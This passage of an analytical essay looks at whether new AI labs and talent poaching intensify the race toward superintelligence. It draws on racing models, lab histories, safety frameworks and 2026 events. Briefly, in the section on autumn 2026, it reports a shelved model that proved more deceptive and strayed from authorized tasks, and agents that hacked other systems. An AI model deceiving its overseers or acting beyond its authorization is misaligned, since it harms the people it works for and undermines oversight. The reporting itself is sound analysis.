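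Poaching spreads some research between labs, but not in the way that openness calms the race in Gan's ideal case. There, labs slow down because they know, before they start a piece of research, that it can't give them a lead. If a researcher leaves six months after a discovery, the old lab has already had it to itself for six months. At Gan's value of κ, a head start that long multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. The researcher then takes part of the discovery to one competitor, which keeps it from the rest. Each lab still builds its own systems and still counts only its own part of the hazard. Gan warns that even deliberate releases fall short of the ideal if they come late or leave some research private, and leaks through hiring are later and less complete than those releases. Gan also warns that published findings reach foreign rivals.

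A weaker form of the argument still holds. A lab that expects departing researchers to take its secrets has less to gain from making discoveries first, and may invest less in speed. None of these models shows whether that effect outweighs the pressure to move faster when its lead narrows.

### Seeing and trusting a rival

Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge of how far their old lab has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, to 67 percent when every team knows them all. But teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. When firms can respond over time, being able to see what a rival is doing may help both of them to stop.

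Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, so adding firms need not prevent them all from stopping if each can immediately see when the others stop.

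If a firm stops first and its rival learns of this late, the firm loses ground while the rival carries on, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. In the simplest example, this happens when the speed of detection falls below rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, α the gain from a firm's own progress, β the harm from its rival's progress and λ the hazard. A higher λ lowers this threshold, so firms need less transparency to stop a more dangerous technology.

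Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms could either both stop at once or race to disaster. Faster monitoring can then do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, faster detection first breaks an agreement to stop together, and detection must become about four times faster still before a firm gains by stopping first.

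*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again instead of having to stop for good. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research when the hazard is high, but not when it is low. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back. If firms keep new models internal before releasing them, restraint at these intermediate levels survives only if the delay is short, because a longer delay would let a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone noticed.

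Both of these models have only two firms, so what they imply about a secretive third is an inference. A lab like SSI, which has released nothing, gives its rivals little evidence of its progress. Two established labs that could watch and trust each other might still refuse to slow down if they couldn't tell whether the newcomer was close behind or would stop when they did. This would apply only if the newcomer were a plausible contender, since a lab far from the frontier would have no prospect of taking the lead. Rivals could get some sign of whether it was one from large chip purchases and from people who had recently worked at the lab.

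## Have the new labs and the hiring push added to the pressure in practice?

People who worry about racing argued against new labs years before Meta's hiring push, starting with OpenAI. In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, then the best-known lab working toward AGI. That May, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December they and others founded OpenAI, and Sutskever left Google to join it.

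Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, later said that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He argued that the few people then working toward AGI had begun to cooperate, and that Musk had turned their work into a contest over who would own the result. Nobody can know whether that cooperation would have lasted, and Google had commercial reasons to press on alone. The effect of ChatGPT, OpenAI's first hit product, is easier to judge. Google had built chatbots but had not released them to the public. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company released its own chatbot, Bard, the following March.

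Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly over safety. They argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and that a careful lab at the frontier can change how its competitors behave. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The obvious objection is that a lab has to advance AI capabilities to stay at the frontier.

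Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, at first tried to avoid adding to the pressure. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, partly so as not to speed up other developers. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot were going around OpenAI before its leaders decided to release ChatGPT. OpenAI had other reasons to launch, such as collecting feedback from users, but if the account is right, Anthropic added to the pressure before it had released a model.

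Some evidence also supports the founders' side. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, although the British government had also asked the companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

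Influence over policies hasn't ended the competition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but it kept the right to decide which projects qualified and when. Anthropic's best model now ranks above OpenAI's on a leading index of capability, and the two companies compete as hard as ever. CTech reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a message that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His criticism is awkward for Anthropic, which was supposed to set an example, though he was attacking the companies' conduct and not the decision to found Anthropic.

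### How SSI and Thinking Machines hoped to be different

SSI drew the same complaint as soon as it launched in 2024. Some people concerned about AI safety saw a familiar pattern, in which an unhappy engineer leaves one lab to start a safer one and market pressure turns the new lab into another competitor. Their view had some support in SSI's founding statement, in which the company promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

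The founders answered that SSI would stay out of the product race. Fortune quoted them as saying that its business model would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever told Bloomberg the company's "first product will be the safe superintelligence", and that it would do nothing else until then. A lab with no chatbot to sell has no reason to cut a month of testing to launch before a competitor.

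This answers only the part of the complaint about losing customers. A developer that fears someone else will reach superintelligence first can't ignore SSI, whether or not SSI sells anything. The rumors about Anthropic in 2022 suggest that silence may not help much either, because competitors respond to what they think a lab has.

Sutskever has since softened the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He thought people would understand powerful AI only once they could see it, and he expected AI companies to become much more cautious then. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, SSI was considering a product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. Even if it went straight for superintelligence, it would release the system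 gradually. SSI has so far kept its original promise to release nothing before superintelligence, but the promise is no longer a fixed rule.

SSI's need for chips has grown too. Sutskever told staff and investors "We have the compute" in the July 2025 message that SSI (2025) posted after Gross left. A year later, when NVIDIA agreed to expand that computing power about tenfold, he said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Investors who pay for computing on that scale will presumably want a return at some point, and SSI will be insulated from commercial pressure only as long as they are willing to wait.

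Thinking Machines has a more ordinary defense, which is that its business doesn't depend on having the most capable model. It sells tools for customizing models and releases the weights of its own. When it launched, it also promised to share code, data and model specifications with outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first model trailed the leading ones, so it gave OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to hurry. But open weights carry a different risk, because a developer can't take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them. The lab also plans a gigawatt of computing with NVIDIA, which is more than it would probably need if it meant to stay behind the leaders.

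### Would fewer labs be safer?

Some people think more labs make the world safer, because a single dominant developer would be worse than a race. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg calls for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argues that people have rarely done well by trusting an absolute power to be kind.

That is a serious argument about tyranny, but it doesn't help much with accidents. If a developer loses control of a system that can do great damage, having five other developers doesn't undo the damage. A balance of power protects people only if defenders can use their own AI fast enough to contain someone else's, and Zuckerberg's critics have no reason to assume this.

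New labs may not spread power very far. Goodman (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI. A new lab has to rent computing power from such companies or take their money. SSI's backers include Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Anthropic grew with investment from Amazon and Google.

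Another defense of the new labs is that the same shortage keeps them from getting enough chips to affect the race. This was a good argument in 2024, but it is weaker now that NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips, has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines. Google and Amazon are designing chips to replace NVIDIA's, so NVIDIA gains from having more customers that aren't. The shortage still delays newcomers, but the best-connected ones can get chips despite it.

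A third defense is that splitting up talented teams slows the leader. It probably does for a while, since a lab that loses the person who ran its training has to reorganize. But OpenAI lost Sutskever, Murati, Schulman and a group of its reasoning researchers within about 14 months, and it still had one of the two strongest public models in November 2026. It might have been further ahead with them. If so, their leaving slowed OpenAI somewhat but also shrank its lead, and in the simplest models of the race, a smaller lead makes the leader cut corners.

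### How Meta's competitors responded to its offers

As the hiring push drew employees away from OpenAI in June 2025, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the departures to a burglary at home. "I feel a visceral feeling right now", he wrote to staff in a memo published by Wired, which reported that he also promised to revise pay. In August OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, worth millions of dollars to some of them, according to The Verge. In December it stopped making new employees wait six months before their shares began to vest.

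Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Amodei said that summer that the company would not compromise its principles of fair pay, and that an employee didn't deserve ten times as much as the person at the next desk just because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. Google used faster vesting and, in Britain, non-compete agreements to retain staff.

These responses were about pay, and it's harder to connect them to faster releases or less testing. Chen told OpenAI's staff to treat the fight with Meta as a "side quest". In July 2025, two weeks after the departures, Altman postponed an open-weight model, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. Losing staff may have contributed to the delay, but a company rushing in response to Meta's offers would have been more likely to skip the tests.

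Higher pay could still add to the pressure indirectly. A lab that spends more to keep its researchers needs more revenue or investment, and it usually gets either by showing better models. The extra pay is small compared with the cost of chips, though. Meta alone expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

### When competitors do change a lab's plans

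Labs have openly sped up in response to competitors, including a newcomer. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate the safety of new models, compared with months previously, and linked the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

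In each of these cases the competitor had a strong model on the market. SSI has never had one, and Thinking Machines' Inkling was no threat to the leaders, so neither lab has yet put the kind of pressure on competitors that DeepSeek or Google did. That may change, because a splinter lab with enough money can become a large rival. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and within two years the Financial Times listed it among the companies OpenAI was hurrying to beat. Anthropic took a similar path.

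The labs' safety rules allow for this kind of pressure. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar exception, on the reasoning that the company would add little to a risk another developer was already creating. Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

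In February 2026, according to Time, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It said it would instead delay if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A cautious developer could defend this change, since a lab that stops alone may hand the lead to someone worse. But each additional competitor makes the first condition harder to meet, because a lab with more rivals is less likely to be sure that it leads.

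Under clauses like OpenAI's, a new lab that released one dangerous model without safeguards could lead labs across the industry to loosen theirs. The model would have to be very capable, which rules out most newcomers. For those that reach the frontier, careful release matters as much as the speed of their progress.

### What researchers can do with their bargaining power

The hiring push also gave researchers more power over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how the shortage of top researchers, and the pay it produced, gave some of them "enormous leverage". At OpenAI, president Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI later backed a transparency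 bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. This is the best argument for letting people move freely, because a researcher who can leave for a competitor next week has less to lose by objecting. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed the concerns he raised when he resigned.

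Employees' power has limits. OpenAI fired three employees in early October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Executives had other reasons to change course, including safety incidents and a political backlash.

Researchers don't always use their leverage to push for caution. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman, hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back, and it did. Sutskever had voted for the removal, and he and others thought the company was neglecting safety for commercial growth. When the most worried researchers leave to found a lab they hope will be safer, they can no longer argue for caution from inside the old one.

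### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

In the clearest recent example of a lab holding back, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The next day, Altman said on CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

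This put OpenAI at a disadvantage in its close competition with Anthropic, and it counts against the view that racing labs will release anything, though it doesn't show that competition had stopped mattering. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had hacked other systems, so a model that went beyond its instructions would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety problem. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

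Zuckerberg would probably see the episode as support for his position. That September he argued that the industry needed no joint slowdown because competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He has a point about failures that customers can see. But a catastrophe would also hurt people who never bought the product, and the developer that caused it could lose no more than its own business.

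Two months later his own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more alarmed. An Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Wang responded on November 22 that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that people were unlikely to keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. He also criticized others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

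Lichtenberg reports that Wang pointed to two signs of restraint at Meta. The company had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. *"Civilizational extinction risk"* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and neither of Meta's steps amounts to backing such a ban. Meanwhile, Meta had raised the lower end of its planned spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

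Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, at the end of November, Altman and Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards in place before each step up. That agreement would be much stronger than the one the industry already has.

President Trump signed the existing agreement at the White House on September 29, 2026, with Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. The six companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding",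 and some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

Outside auditors could make the labs more willing to trust one another, which matters if they are ever to slow down together. But none of the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth. SSI and Thinking Machines didn't sign, and although their investor NVIDIA did, the reported terms cover each signer's internal controls, not the labs it invests in.
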